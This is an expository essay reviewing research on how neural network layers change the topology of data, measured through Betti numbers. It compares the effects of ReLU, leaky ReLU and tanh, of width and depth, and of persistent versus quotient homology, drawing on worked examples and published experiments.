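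Rounding can merge two points, but only if their rounded outputs agree at every neuron. In a layer of fifteen neurons, saturation achieves this only if it pushes both points into the same corner of a fifteen-dimensional cube. That could happen in the last layers of a heavily trained network, where outputs are already close to 0 or 1, but it seems less likely in the early layers. Running the same trained networks at several precisions would test this. If rounding causes the fall in Betti numbers, they should fall in earlier layers at lower precision.

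Leaky ReLU is a bigger problem for the explanation. It is injective, because multiplying negative outputs by 5 undoes it, and it never levels off, so it has no plateau on which rounding could merge points. Naitzat and colleagues group it with ReLU as a nonsmooth function, but its effect on topology is like that of tanh, which is also injective.

They use leaky ReLU to argue against the view that ReLU works well because it avoids vanishing gradients, a problem in which the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. Leaky ReLU avoids this problem too, yet ReLU simplifies topology faster. They write that the topological view "perfectly explains why". That view does predict a difference between the two functions, but it also predicts that a leaky ReLU network whose affine maps are injective won't reduce the Betti numbers at all.

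The measured β0 of D-I nevertheless fell in leaky ReLU networks, most of which had fifteen neurons in every hidden layer. With that width, the first affine map takes the plane into fifteen dimensions and is injective unless its matrix has rank below 2. The later maps between hidden layers have square matrices, which are almost always invertible. Unless training produced a rank-deficient matrix, the class still consisted of nine separate discs at the last hidden layer, and the measured fall up to that point did not reflect a fall in the true Betti numbers.

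At ε = 2.5, the topological complexity of the MNIST zeros jumped between layers 3 and 5 and then fell. By the same reasoning, tanh layers of equal width with invertible matrices could not have produced either change in exact arithmetic.

### Narrowing layers

The argument so far assumes that the affine map merges no points. A layer with fewer neurons than inputs always merges some points of its input space, whatever its activation function. *Topological Deep Learning* (Hajij and Istvan, 2021) uses this to show that a network whose first layer is narrower than its input will fail on some data sets.

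Suppose the first layer takes n numbers to k, with k smaller than n. Its matrix W then sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so moving an input in the direction of v doesn't change the layer's output. Hajij and Istvan take class A to be a ball of radius 0.9 around the origin and class B to be a shell around it, from radius 1 to radius 2. The line through the origin in the direction of v passes through both classes, and the layer sends that whole line to one point. It therefore merges points of A with points of B, and later layers cannot separate them.

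In that example, merging points prevents correct classification because it mixes the classes. Merging points within one class does not cause this problem, and a tanh network with a narrowing layer can do it in exact arithmetic. Tanh networks are therefore not guaranteed to preserve topology without a condition on their affine maps.

A narrowing layer can still keep all the points of a class distinct, because the class may have a much lower dimension than the space around it. Almost every linear map into 2d + 1 or more dimensions is injective on a given smooth compact manifold of dimension d. Five neurons are therefore usually enough to keep the points of the flat discs in D-I distinct, and seven are usually enough for the three-dimensional shapes in D-II and D-III. Below those widths, collisions become hard to avoid.

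### An example with two intervals

The choice between ReLU and tanh can make little difference. In one example on the number line, class A consists of the intervals [−3, −2] and [2, 3], and class B is the interval [−1, 1] between them. One neuron can't separate the classes, because neither activation function reverses the order of numbers, so B would stay between the two intervals of A.

Two ReLU neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can make the classes linearly separable. They send a positive x to (x, 0) and a negative x to (0, −x), which bends the line into an L. One piece of A lies on each arm, and B occupies the part of the L around the corner. The two outputs add up to between 2 and 3 for points of A and to between 0 and 1 for points of B, so the straight line on which the sum is 1.5 separates the classes. A still has two pieces after this layer.

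A second layer with one neuron computes the sum, which is |x|, so −2.5 and 2.5 both become 2.5. The layer folds A into the single interval [2, 3], and B becomes [0, 1]. The true β0 of A falls from 2 to 1, and the cut at 1.5 still separates the classes.

The one-layer and two-layer networks classify every point the same way. The one-layer network also adds the two numbers, but in its score function, after the last layer where one would count pieces. So whether a measurement finds a change of topology can depend on where the layers end and the score function begins.

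Tanh can make the same fold. Let two neurons compute tanh(x − 1.5) and tanh(x + 1.5), and let the next layer take the difference:

g(x) = tanh(x − 1.5) − tanh(x + 1.5)

This function has the same value at x and −x, so it merges the two intervals of A exactly, without relying on rounding. It sends B to about [−1.81, −1.45] and A to about [−0.54, −0.09], so a cut at −1 separates them. The second layer's tanh then changes these values but doesn't undo the merging. The merging happens in the affine map from two numbers to one. For every x, the first layer sends x and −x to points on a common line in the direction (1, 1), and the affine map is constant along each such line.

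ReLU does have an advantage when the second layer isn't narrower than the first. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of the two ReLU neurons in the first layer, and let two neurons in the second layer compute h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ − 4 before the activation. This affine map is invertible, so it merges no points. But h₁ − h₂ equals x, which never exceeds 3, so the second neuron's value is negative at every point of both classes. ReLU turns all of these values into zero, and only |x| remains. With tanh or leaky ReLU, the second neuron's output would still depend on x, and the two pieces of A would stay apart.

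The table shows whether a layer can change the true Betti numbers of a class in exact arithmetic.

| Affine map | tanh | Leaky ReLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injective on the class | No | No | Yes, by switching neurons off |
| Merges points of the class | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hajij and Istvan observed merging of both kinds in a small trained ReLU network, whose layers had widths 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2 before the output. The data came from an annulus, with one class in parts on either side of the other. Plots of the activations showed the third layer collapsing the data onto a curve, even though the layer had two dimensions available, and the last affine maps gluing the separated parts. A network doesn't have to glue the parts to send them to the same region, although Hajij and Istvan write that it does. In the two-interval example, both pieces of A can lie on the same side of a line without touching.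 The plots are a useful illustration, but they show only one network and can't distinguish parts that touch from parts that nearly touch.

### Rank and overlap

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, passing its number along, or off, giving zero. Inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form a linear region, a convex polyhedron on which the whole network acts as one affine map. Beshkov identifies exactly two ways a ReLU network can merge two points, depending on whether they lie in the same linear region or in different ones.

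Within a single region, the affine map can merge points only by flattening the region in some direction. Beshkov calls this the rank source, because the rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its output spans. In the extreme case, every neuron in a layer is off, so the rank is zero and the whole region maps to one point. Naitzat and colleagues have this case in mind when they call ReLU a "quintessential tool" for changing topology, because an affine map can move any complicated part of the data to where ReLU collapses it.

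But this tool is of limited use for tangled classes. The set of inputs that switch off every neuron in a layer is convex, so if it contains a ring, it also contains everything inside the ring. In D-I, every hole of class b has a disc of class a in it. A layer that collapsed the edge of a hole to a point would collapse the disc to the same point and mix the classes, unless the network had first moved the disc out of the hole.

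Points from different regions merge when the images of those regions intersect, which Beshkov calls the overlap source. For example, a network that computes |x| has slope −1 on the negative numbers and slope 1 on the positive numbers. It flattens neither region, but it maps both onto the positive numbers, so x and −x merge.

Beshkov shows that a network can solve the same problem by either route. In the XOR problem, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the other. No straight line separates the classes. His solution by rank has one layer, with neurons ReLU(y − x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − y − 0.5). Both neurons output 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the layer collapses these points to the origin. It maps (1, 0) to (0, 0.5) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), and a line can then separate the classes.

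His solution by overlap has four neurons in the first layer and two in the second. The first layer sends (0, 0) to (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) and (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), so the two points activate different neurons and stay apart. The second layer subtracts the second output from the first and the fourth from the third, which sends both points to (0, 0). The other two points go to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a line again separates the classes.

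Overlap needs at least two layers. A ReLU neuron's output is positive exactly when the neuron is on, so two inputs with the same output from one layer must come from the same region of that layer. A single layer can therefore merge points only through a loss of rank. If two points first coincide at layer 5, their images at layer 4 are different but switch on the same neurons in layer 5, and the affine map that those neurons compute must flatten the direction between them. This merging counts as overlap for the network as a whole if the original points lie in different linear regions of the network.

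One hidden layer can set up many overlaps between regions. Summing ReLU neurons with alternating positive and negative weights gives a zigzag function, which folds the number line over itself many times. Beshkov uses such a function to show that the number of overlapping pairs of regions can grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons. Suppose that class A is nine intervals, with an interval of class B in each of the eight gaps. A zigzag with its peaks in A and its troughs in B merges all nine pieces at once, and it can be built with about eighteen hidden neurons. Networks therefore don't have to merge pieces gradually over many layers. If trained networks do so, the cause must be their training or their limited width.

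The distinction between the two sources also makes true Betti numbers easier to compute. Beshkov proves that the rank source can be ignored if the part of the class in each linear region is convex. A convex set has one piece and no holes, and flattening it gives another convex set, so the topology changes only if the images of different regions overlap. Beshkov uses this result when computing overlaps in trained networks.

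The condition is necessary for some shapes. The circle with a gap in its lower left quarter became a loop because ReLU sent both of its ends to the origin. Both ends lie in the linear region where both neurons are off, but the gap between them makes the part of the curve in that region non-convex. A calculation based on overlap alone would miss the new loop. Beshkov expects such cases to become rarer in larger networks, whose smaller regions cut the class into simpler parts, though he describes this as a heuristic argument.

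## How do activation function, width and depth affect the fall?

In exact arithmetic, tanh and leaky ReLU have the same effect on topology, since a layer using either one merges points only if its affine map does. The Betti numbers measured in the 2020 experiments did not follow the pattern this implies, in which tanh and leaky ReLU give similar curves and only ReLU differs. The experiments also found, on more limited evidence, that pieces merge earlier in very narrow networks and that most of the fall in shallow networks happens in the last layers.

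### Activation function

Naitzat and colleagues compared ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh in 295 otherwise identical networks, each with ten layers and fifteen neurons in each of the nine hidden layers. On all three simulated data sets, the Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU, then with leaky ReLU, and most slowly with tanh, whose curves were also the least regular. Each function's curve was nearly the same in another 184 wider networks trained on D-II and D-III, so the order isn't specific to a width of fifteen. The MNIST zeros follow the same order at the smallest scale.

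Compression might explain the gap between leaky ReLU and tanh, which merging can't easily do. Leaky ReLU shrinks the differences between negative numbers to a fifth of their size, so it can bring two pieces of a class close enough for the neighbour graph to join them without making them touch. Tanh leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and compresses only those far from zero, so its effect depends on how large the numbers in a layer are.

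Varying the slope that the activation function applies to negative numbers could test whether merging or compression causes the difference between ReLU and leaky ReLU. A slope of 0 gives ReLU, 0.2 gives the leaky ReLU used in the experiments, and 1 leaves only the affine map. The activation function is injective at every positive slope, so it can merge points only when the slope is 0. If merging causes the difference, the curves should change abruptly when the slope reaches 0, and if compression causes it, they should change gradually. Naitzat and colleagues used only 0 and 0.2, so their results fit both explanations.

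### Width

Naitzat and colleagues compared three shapes of ten-layer network on D-I, all with leaky ReLU. The narrow networks had about six neurons per layer and the wide ones had fifty. The bottleneck networks had fifteen neurons in every hidden layer except one, which had three. The discs merged earlier in the narrow networks than in the wide ones, and the bottleneck produced a large drop in β0. On D-II and D-III, the researchers found a negligible difference between widths of fifteen and fifty with all three activation functions.

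Apart from the output layer, the bottleneck is the only place in these leaky ReLU networks where real merging is likely. Before it, the discs are nine two-dimensional sheets in fifteen-dimensional space, where two sheets almost never intersect. In three dimensions, two sheets can cross along a curve, and a small change in the weights moves the crossing without removing it, so the true β0 can fall at the three-neuron bottleneck. Five or six neurons are usually enough to keep the sheets apart, so this argument doesn't explain the early fall in the narrow networks.

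The paper is inconsistent about the layer widths of the narrow networks. They have six neurons per layer in the text, five in the graph's legend, and five with a middle layer of three in the list of architectures. If the list is right, the narrow networks contained a bottleneck too, and the comparison can't separate the effect of general narrowness from that of one tight layer. For D-II, the list gives the wider networks 25 neurons per layer, not 50, which would make the negligible difference less surprising. Naitzat and colleagues also trained the bottleneck networks with a different schedule for the learning rate, the size of each training step.

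Selection could also bias the results for narrow networks. As width fell below fifteen, a growing share of networks failed to reach near-perfect accuracy, and the researchers measured only those that succeeded. They don't report how many failed. If narrow networks can succeed only by merging pieces early, the measured ones would merge them early even if most narrow networks don't.

Such failures are common when a network is too narrow for its data. Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018, *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*) trained ReLU networks of one to six layers on discs and rings in the plane, with up to 30 pieces and 30 loops. They varied the width of the first layer from 1 to 500 and trained each architecture from 100 random sets of starting weights. Below a certain width, even the best runs failed to reach low error, and more complicated data needed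 more neurons. For example, three-layer networks failed on a class with two pieces and one loop if the first layer had fewer than four neurons.

### Depth

Naitzat and colleagues varied the depth of networks with fifteen neurons per hidden layer. They tested four, eight and ten layers on D-I, several depths from four to ten layers on D-II, and six, eight and ten layers on D-III. In the shallower networks, the fall was concentrated in the final layers, which produced larger drops than in the deeper networks, while the first layers contributed no more.

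Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Every network in the sample was successful and ended in a similar state, so the average drop per layer had to be larger in the shallow ones. For example, nine discs need eight mergers to become one piece, which averages two per layer in a four-layer network and 0.8 in a ten-layer one. The small change in the Betti numbers across the early layers is more informative.

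The paper describes this finding in two ways that don't quite agree. According to the abstract, a deep network "spreads topological changes more evenly across all layers". According to the overview, the changes "are minor in the first few layers and occur mainly in the later layers". Both can be true if the fall is spread over more layers in a deeper network but still comes towards the end. The fall doesn't always come late, though. For the MNIST zeros at ε = 1.5, the largest single drop came in the first layer with all three activation functions.

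Aligning the four-, eight- and ten-layer curves at the output instead of the input would help show whether depth spreads the fall out. The deeper networks' curves would still be more gradual if it did. If the curves coincided instead, the fall would happen over the last few layers, and extra depth would only add layers before it.

As with width, the results include only successful networks, and the success rate dropped noticeably below a certain depth. The deeper networks were also larger, with 135 hidden neurons at ten layers compared with 45 at four, so the experiments don't show whether depth matters when the total number of neurons is fixed.

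### Size and lateness in predictive coding networks

Shaw and colleagues studied width in more detail with their predictive coding networks on D-I. These networks reduce the mismatch between each layer and the next layer's prediction of it. If x is the activation of a neuron, μ the value predicted for it and σ² its variance, the mismatch, or energy, is

F = ½ Σ (x − μ)² / σ²

summed over neurons and layers. The network lowers F by adjusting its hidden activations when it processes an input, its weights during training, and the input itself when it reconstructs one from a fixed class label.

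Shaw and colleagues tried twelve sets of widths for the eight hidden layers, most of them with all three activation functions. They used 30 networks for each of the 33 combinations.

To compare so many curves, they reduced each one to a single number, the centre of mass of topological simplification (COM). It is the average layer at which β0 falls, with each layer weighted by the size of its drop. Let β0(j) be the number of pieces measured at layer j, with layer 0 as the input and layer 9 as the output. Then

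m(ℓ) = the smallest of β0(0), β0(1), …, β0(ℓ)

Δ(ℓ) = m(ℓ − 1) − m(ℓ)

COM = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums running over ℓ = 1 to 9

For example, suppose the count stays at 9 up to layer 6, falls to 5 at layer 7 and reaches 1 at layer 8. Four pieces disappear at layer 7 and four at layer 8, so the COM is 7.5.

m(ℓ) is a running minimum, so it ignores every rise. If the count in the example also dipped to 5 at layer 1 and returned to 9 at layer 2, the formula would place the first four mergers at layer 1 and the COM would drop to 4.5. The true β0 can't rise, so one of the two measurements must be wrong. The running minimum corrects the error if the 9 is wrong, but keeps it if the 5 is wrong, perhaps because a narrow layer temporarily squeezed the discs together.

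The COM was higher in networks with more hidden neurons in total. Shaw and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also fitted a straight line for each activation function.

| Activation function | Rank correlation of size with COM | Extra layers of delay per 100 neurons | Share of variation the line explains (R²) |
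|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.76 | 1.79 | 0.59 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| tanh | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Across networks of 130 to 240 hidden neurons, the fitted delay is about two layers for ReLU and one for the other functions. Shaw and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks are the most sensitive to size. The slopes don't show which function merges the discs earliest, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the order found in 2020.

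Their explanation is that larger networks can separate the classes by bending the data in complicated ways while preserving its topology, whereas smaller ones may have to merge pieces early. This is plausible, but the design doesn't separate the effect of a network's size from the effect of narrowing its layers. Half of the architectures narrow towards the output, including three of the four smallest. The discs may merge wherever the layers become narrow, whatever the network's total size. It would be useful to compare the network with eight layers of 24 neurons to the one with four layers of 30 followed by four of 18, because both have 192 neurons but only the second narrows.

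The running minimum could also exaggerate the link with size if narrow layers cause temporary dips. Shaw and colleagues offer some evidence against such dips from ReLU networks whose layers alternated between 30 and 15 neurons. The average β0 fell steadily and didn't recover at each wider layer. This evidence covers only one architecture, and β0 may still have risen in individual runs.

The difference between predictive coding and ordinary feedforward networks was larger than the effect of size. For every combination of widths and activation function, the predictive coding networks had a higher COM than feedforward networks with the same layers and accuracy. The gap averaged 3.6 layers, which is large given that the COM can only lie between 1 and 9. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Shaw and colleagues repeatedly resampled the networks and recomputed it, which gave a p-value below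 0.0001. They report the correlation with size only for predictive coding networks, so it is unclear whether it also holds for feedforward ones. Naitzat and colleagues found in 2020 that width had a negligible effect on D-II and D-III, which suggests that it may not, but they used different data sets and had no comparable measure of lateness.

### Does late merging help reconstruction?

Shaw and colleagues also tested whether networks that merge the discs later reconstruct inputs better. Each network produced 1,000 reconstructions from class labels, and the error was the average distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training point of the same class. Across architectures, the rank correlation between COM and this error was −0.58, so networks that merged the discs later tended to have lower error. The error was 0.024 for leaky ReLU networks with 30 neurons in every layer and 0.122 for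 ReLU networks whose last four layers had only 10. Reconstructions from these ReLU networks scattered well outside the discs.

Shaw and colleagues attribute the correlation to lost information, with early merging removing the distinctions between discs that a reconstruction needs. I put less weight on the correlation than they do, because a network's size could make it both merge later and reconstruct better. The activation function could also contribute. They analysed each function separately when comparing size with COM, because the choice of function could confound the result, but they give only one overall figure for reconstruction. The error measure also doesn't check whether the reconstructions cover all nine discs, so a network that always reconstructed the same training point would have an error of zero.

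On MNIST, the reconstructions were too poor to use. Shaw and colleagues compared the COM of tanh networks with 4,096, 1,920 and 1,440 hidden neurons, this time counting loops as well as pieces. They describe the trends as consistent with D-I, but note that they had too few architectures to calculate a correlation with size.

### What can depth and width achieve in principle?

The experiments cover a few architectures, all with trained weights. Several theorems are instead about how much a network of a given depth and width could do with the best possible weights. These theorems concern the decision region, which is the set of all inputs the network assigns to one class. For a network with a single output F(x), this is the set where F is on one side of zero.

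A deep network can create many separate regions with few neurons by folding its input repeatedly. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half, so it folds the interval in two and stretches it to its original length. Suppose a network applies t ten times and then accepts only values between 0.4 and 0.6. Its decision region has 1,024 separate intervals, because each fold doubles the number of inputs that lead to the same value. The network needs two neurons for each fold and two for the final test, or 22 in all. A network with a single hidden layer would need about 2,000 neurons for the same region, because each ReLU neuron adds at most one bend to the graph of F.

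The example is also a case of topological simplification when followed from input to output. If the class is exactly those 1,024 intervals, each fold halves the number of pieces until one is left.

In *On the complexity of shallow and deep neural network classifiers* (2014), Bianchini and Scarselli bounded the sum of the Betti numbers of the decision region for networks with n inputs and h hidden neurons in l hidden layers. An upper bound holds for every network of the given type, and a lower bound is reached by at least one. A sigmoid here is any increasing function that levels off at both ends, such as tanh or arctan.

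| Hidden layers | Activation function | Type of bound | Sum of Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | arctan | Upper | order of (n + h)^(n + 2) |
| One | Any sigmoid | Lower | ((h − 1)/n)^n |
| Many | tanh | Upper | order of 2^(h(h − 1)/2) · (nl + n)^(n + h) |
| Many | Any sigmoid | Lower | 2^(l − 1) |

For a fixed number of inputs, the upper bound for one hidden layer of arctan neurons grows only as a power of h, whereas the lower bound for deep networks doubles with every layer. Bianchini and Scarselli could not prove the corresponding upper bound for one hidden layer of tanh neurons. But the lower bound for deep networks covers tanh, so the slow fall in tanh networks doesn't mean they can't produce complicated decision regions.

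These bounds apply to the sum of all the Betti numbers and don't cover ReLU. Guss and Salakhutdinov conjectured from experiments with trained ReLU networks that the largest possible β0 grows at least as fast as the first layer's width raised to the power of the number of layers. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2023) proved a lower bound that settles this conjecture and extends to every Betti number.

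Their result concerns a ReLU network with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L. Each hidden layer must have at least 2d neurons, and the last at least 4d. Define

M = the product of 2⌊n_ℓ / 2d⌋ over every hidden layer except the last

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Up to constant factors, some choice of weights gives a decision region with

- β0 at least M^d · n_L
- βₖ at least M^k · n_L, for each k from 1 to d − 1

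For any choice of weights, β0 and β_(d−1) are at most of order (n₁ n₂ … n_L)^d, and the Betti numbers in between are at most of order (n₁ n₂ … n_L)^(d²). With a fixed number of layers, these upper bounds grow polynomially with width. If the depth can grow, the Betti numbers can increase exponentially with the number of neurons.

The proof of the lower bound uses the folding idea in d dimensions. All the hidden layers but the last fold a cube onto itself many times, so that each of M^d small cubes maps onto the whole cube. The last hidden layer cuts a pattern of shells into the whole cube, and unfolding copies this pattern into every small cube. The upper bound on β0 comes from counting linear regions. The decision region is convex within each linear region, so it has at most one piece there, and β0 can't exceed the number of linear regions.

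For inputs in the plane, one hidden layer of 60 neurons makes at most 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 linear regions, so the decision region has at most 1,831 pieces. With the same 60 neurons in four layers of fifteen, M is 6³ = 216, and Ergen and Grillo's construction gives more than 70,000 pieces. The construction still works after small changes to the weights, but the theorem doesn't show how often training finds such weights.

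The same calculation suggests that the shallow networks of 2020 had enough capacity. With three hidden layers of fifteen ReLU neurons each, the construction gives more than 2,000 pieces in the plane, while D-I has only nine discs. Shallow networks were probably hard to train to near-perfect accuracy because good weights were hard to find.

Ergen and Grillo present their bounds as limits on topological simplification, because the network maps the whole decision region to one half of the number line, which is topologically trivial. The bounds limit how complicated the region can be at the input, but they don't limit the Betti numbers of a class at the layers in between or determine at which layers those numbers fall.

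A complicated class doesn't always need a complicated decision region. If a class consists of a thousand separate dots inside one disc, and the other class lies entirely outside the disc, the decision region can be the disc itself. Guss and Salakhutdinov prove that an architecture must make errors if it can't produce a decision region with the same Betti numbers as the class, but they assume that the two classes together fill the whole space. If there are gaps between the classes, a simpler region may be enough. A simpler region isn't enough in D-I, because class b surrounds each disc of class a, so any region that contains the discs and avoids class b has at least nine pieces.

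These distinctions matter for the claim by Naitzat and colleagues that topologically more complex data require deeper networks. The thousand dots need little depth because they are not entangled with the other class. Ergen and Grillo show that even when the decision region has to be complicated, two sufficiently wide hidden layers can produce arbitrarily large Betti numbers. Greater depth greatly reduces the number of neurons needed.

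## Is the measured fall a change of topology or of geometry?

The Betti numbers in the 2020 curves are measured, so they can fall in two ways. A layer may merge points of the class, which can change its topology, or it may just bring pieces closer together and shrink holes, which changes only its geometry. The theorems about injective maps imply that the fall before the output layer was geometric in most of the tanh and leaky ReLU networks. In ReLU networks, either cause is possible. The best evidence there comes from Beshkov's quotient homology, which searches for merged points directly instead of measuring distances between activations.

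### How stretching changes the count

Suppose a class consists of the intervals [−5, −3] and [1, 3], and we sample the points −5, −4, −3, 1, 2 and 3. With Euclidean distance and ε = 2, the sample has two pieces, because the gap between −3 and 1 is 4. Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.2 moves the points to −1, −0.8, −0.6, 1, 2 and 3. The gap is now 1.6, so at ε = 2 the sample has one piece. The class itself still has two, [−1, −0.6] and [1, 3].

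Graph geodesic distance produces the same error here. Naitzat and colleagues describe it as "robust to geometric changes", which is true when a layer stretches the whole cloud by one factor. But leaky ReLU compresses only the negative numbers. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of the point 1 are 2 and 3 before the layer, and 2 and −0.6 after it. The new edge joins the two pieces, so the measured β0 falls from 2 to 1.

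Uneven stretching can also raise the count. Suppose the single interval [−2.5, 2.5] is sampled at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. With k = 2, the graph connects all six points. Tanh moves them to about ±0.46, ±0.91 and ±0.99, which crowds the outer points together. The two nearest neighbours of 0.46 are now 0.91 and 0.99, and those of −0.46 are −0.91 and −0.99, so no edge joins the positive points to the negative ones. The measured β0 rises from 1 to 2, although tanh maps the interval to a single interval.

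A denser sample corrects both errors. If the points in each example are 0.1 apart before the layer, k = 2 gives the right number of pieces afterwards. One could therefore test the 2020 curves by recomputing them with more points and checking whether the pieces still merge at the same layers, as they should if the mergers are true. False mergers should move to a later layer or disappear. For D-I, a larger sample already exists, because Naitzat and colleagues trained on more points than they used for homology.

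### Two checks on the 2020 curves

Neither of the following checks is a new experiment. They are deductions, which compare the 2020 curves with what the theorems allow.

The first concerns the tanh networks in which the measured β0 of D-I rose from one layer to the next, which is impossible under a continuous map. The six-point example shows one way such a rise can happen. The rises prove that the procedure made errors, but there may be only a few, and the overall trend could still be correct.

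The other check covers far more networks. Tanh and leaky ReLU networks with the same width in every hidden layer are almost certainly injective up to the last hidden layer. The 2020 list includes 365 such tanh networks and 486 such leaky ReLU networks, together two thirds of its 1,286 networks. Even if a weight matrix lost some rank in training, the network would usually still be injective on the data up to that layer, because layers of fifteen or more neurons have more dimensions than the data needs.

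In exact arithmetic, then, the classes in these 851 networks almost certainly kept their original Betti numbers through every hidden layer. Only the output layer, with its two neurons, was narrow enough to merge points. A correct curve for the nine discs would stay at 9 through the last hidden layer and could drop only at the output layer, but the measured curves fall across the hidden layers.

Rounding could only speed up the fall under tanh, so it can't explain why the fall is faster under leaky ReLU. The difference must then reflect how quickly the two functions squeeze the data.

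Naitzat and colleagues distinguished geometry from topology, writing in the preprint that the initial layers mostly change geometry and that topological changes happen in deeper layers. But they distinguished the two by whether the measured Betti numbers changed, which assumes that only topology affects the measurement.

The check leaves out 60 leaky ReLU networks with a three-neuron layer, where real merging is likely, and all 375 ReLU networks. A ReLU layer can merge points at any width by switching neurons off, so we have to find out whether that happened in the ReLU networks.

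### Searching for merged points

Beshkov uses quotient homology, which starts from the input, where he knows the topology of the class, instead of measuring the cloud of activations. He works out which inputs the network maps to the same point at a given layer and glues them together. For a compact class, the result is homeomorphic to the image of the class at that layer, so it has the same Betti numbers.

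He first sorts the sampled inputs into linear regions by recording which neurons each input switches on in every layer up to the one under study. Each neuron adds one linear inequality, so a region is the set of all x with Ax ≤ b, where A and b are computed from the weights. He gets the region's affine map by deleting the neurons that are off and multiplying the remaining matrices.

The next step is to look for overlaps between the images of different regions. Take a sampled point p in region 1, where the network acts as Φ₁, and a second region with its own map Φ₂. Beshkov looks for an x such that

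A₂x ≤ b₂ and Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p)

The inequality places x in region 2, and the equation gives x the same output as p. Finding such an x is a linear program with no quantity to maximise, so we only need to check whether a solution exists. The partner x doesn't have to be in the sample, which is essential because a finite sample would hardly ever contain two points that the network sends to exactly the same place.

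For example, in the network that folds the number line, class A consists of [−3, −2] and [2, 3], the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer adds them. The first layer maps −2.5 to (0, 2.5) and every positive x to (x, 0). No positive x gives (0, 2.5), so the program has no solution and the two pieces stay separate. After the second layer, −2.5 has become 2.5 and every positive x is back to its original value, so x = 2.5 solves the program and the pieces merge. The method therefore correctly gives β0 = 2 at the input, 2 after the first layer and 1 after the second.

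Measuring at a fixed Euclidean scale can make this merger appear a layer too early. At ε = 3, the pieces are separate at the input, where the gap is 4. But after the first layer, the nearest points, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are 2.83 apart, so the measured β0 is already 1.

Beshkov then collects the overlapping pairs into groups, so that if p is paired with q and q with r, all three belong to the same group. He sets the distances within each group to zero and recomputes all other distances as shortest routes, where a jump between two points in the same group has length zero. For example, if eleven points lie at 0, 1, …, 10 on a line and the network merges the two ends, the distance from 1 to 9 falls from 8 to 2, and the line becomes a loop. Finally, he runs persistent homology on the input points with these new distances.

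Beshkov calls the approach "metric-free", which is true of the activations, but it still needs a distance and a scale to recover the shape of the original input sample. The advantage is that the network can't distort that measurement, since it is made before any layer acts.

He first tried the method on curves, training networks with layers of 50 neurons to map 500 evenly spaced points of an interval onto random curves in the plane. An interval has no loop, so the image can have one only if the network merges points. In one example, the ends of the curve came close without touching. Persistent homology found a loop, while quotient homology correctly found none. In another, the network did merge points, and both methods found two loops. Among ten further curves, quotient homology missed a merger in one and arguably in a second.

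### A slower fall in ReLU networks

Beshkov then returned to D-I, D-II and D-III, using 30 ReLU networks for each. The networks had layers of fifteen neurons and an accuracy above 99.9%. His samples for D-II and D-III were smaller than the original ones, so he chose k again using the 2020 procedure. This gave 14 for D-I, as before, and 19 instead of 35 for D-II and D-III.

He reproduced the fast fall in Betti numbers with graph geodesic distance. With quotient homology, the Betti numbers for pieces, loops and cavities fell more slowly in all three data sets. He concludes that the networks "might initially twist the manifolds to look like they have lost topological features", while the real changes happen more gradually.

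This is strong evidence that the 2020 method overstates early simplification in ReLU networks too, because Beshkov kept the data and training set-up the same and changed only the way of counting. His curves still fall, but later, so the result doesn't show that ReLU networks leave topology unchanged.

Beshkov also computed the rank of the affine map in each region and found that regions of lower rank were very rare. The collapse to a single point that Naitzat and colleagues had in mind for ReLU would show up as a region of rank zero. So merging in Beshkov's networks seems to have come mostly from overlaps between regions.

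In a separate test, he used four nested spheres with radii 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, alternating between two classes. He ran the test with circles, ordinary spheres and three-dimensional spheres, sampling 500 points from each and training ten networks for each dimension. Each hidden layer had 25 neurons, and the output layer had two. In the network he plots layer by layer, overlaps appeared only in the last layer.

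We would expect roughly this from the layer widths alone, because the spheres have ample room in 25 dimensions (unless most of the neurons are off) but have to share a plane in the output layer. The plot shows overlaps in the last layer both before and after training.

### Missed and spurious gluings

Quotient homology has errors of its own, and they run in both directions.

The method can miss mergers. A layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which is too many to check, so Beshkov examines only the regions that contain at least one sampled point. If a point's partner lies in a region with no sampled points, he doesn't find it. To save time, he also skips pairs that are further apart than a threshold, which he set at 1 in most experiments and at 10 for D-I to D-III. The method therefore uses a distance, though not to define a merger.

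The search can also miss crossings that have fewer dimensions than the sheets themselves. Suppose a layer of three neurons makes two flat sheets cross along a line. The sheets touch, so the true β0 falls from 2 to 1. But the linear program starts from a sampled point, which almost never lies exactly on that line. The search works only where two images share a whole patch, which in D-I means that both must lie in the same plane. It should therefore miss crossings wherever only three or four neurons are active, as might happen late in a heavily trained network. This would make the quotient curves fall too slowly.

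It can also find mergers that did not happen, because the linear program accepts any x in the second region, even one outside the class. Suppose class A is [−3, −2] and [4, 5] and the network folds the line as before. The pieces end up at [2, 3] and [4, 5], which don't touch. But −2.5 lands on the same point as 2.5, which is in the same region as [4, 5], and 4.5 lands on the same point as −4.5, which is in the same region as [−3, −2]. Beshkov's algorithm groups all the sampled points that lie in an overlap between two regions, so it would glue these pieces together and make the curves fall too fast.

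No one has measured the net effect of these errors. The direction of Beshkov's result seems fairly reliable, because it agrees with what the theorems imply for tanh and leaky ReLU networks. The size of the gap between his two curves is much less certain.

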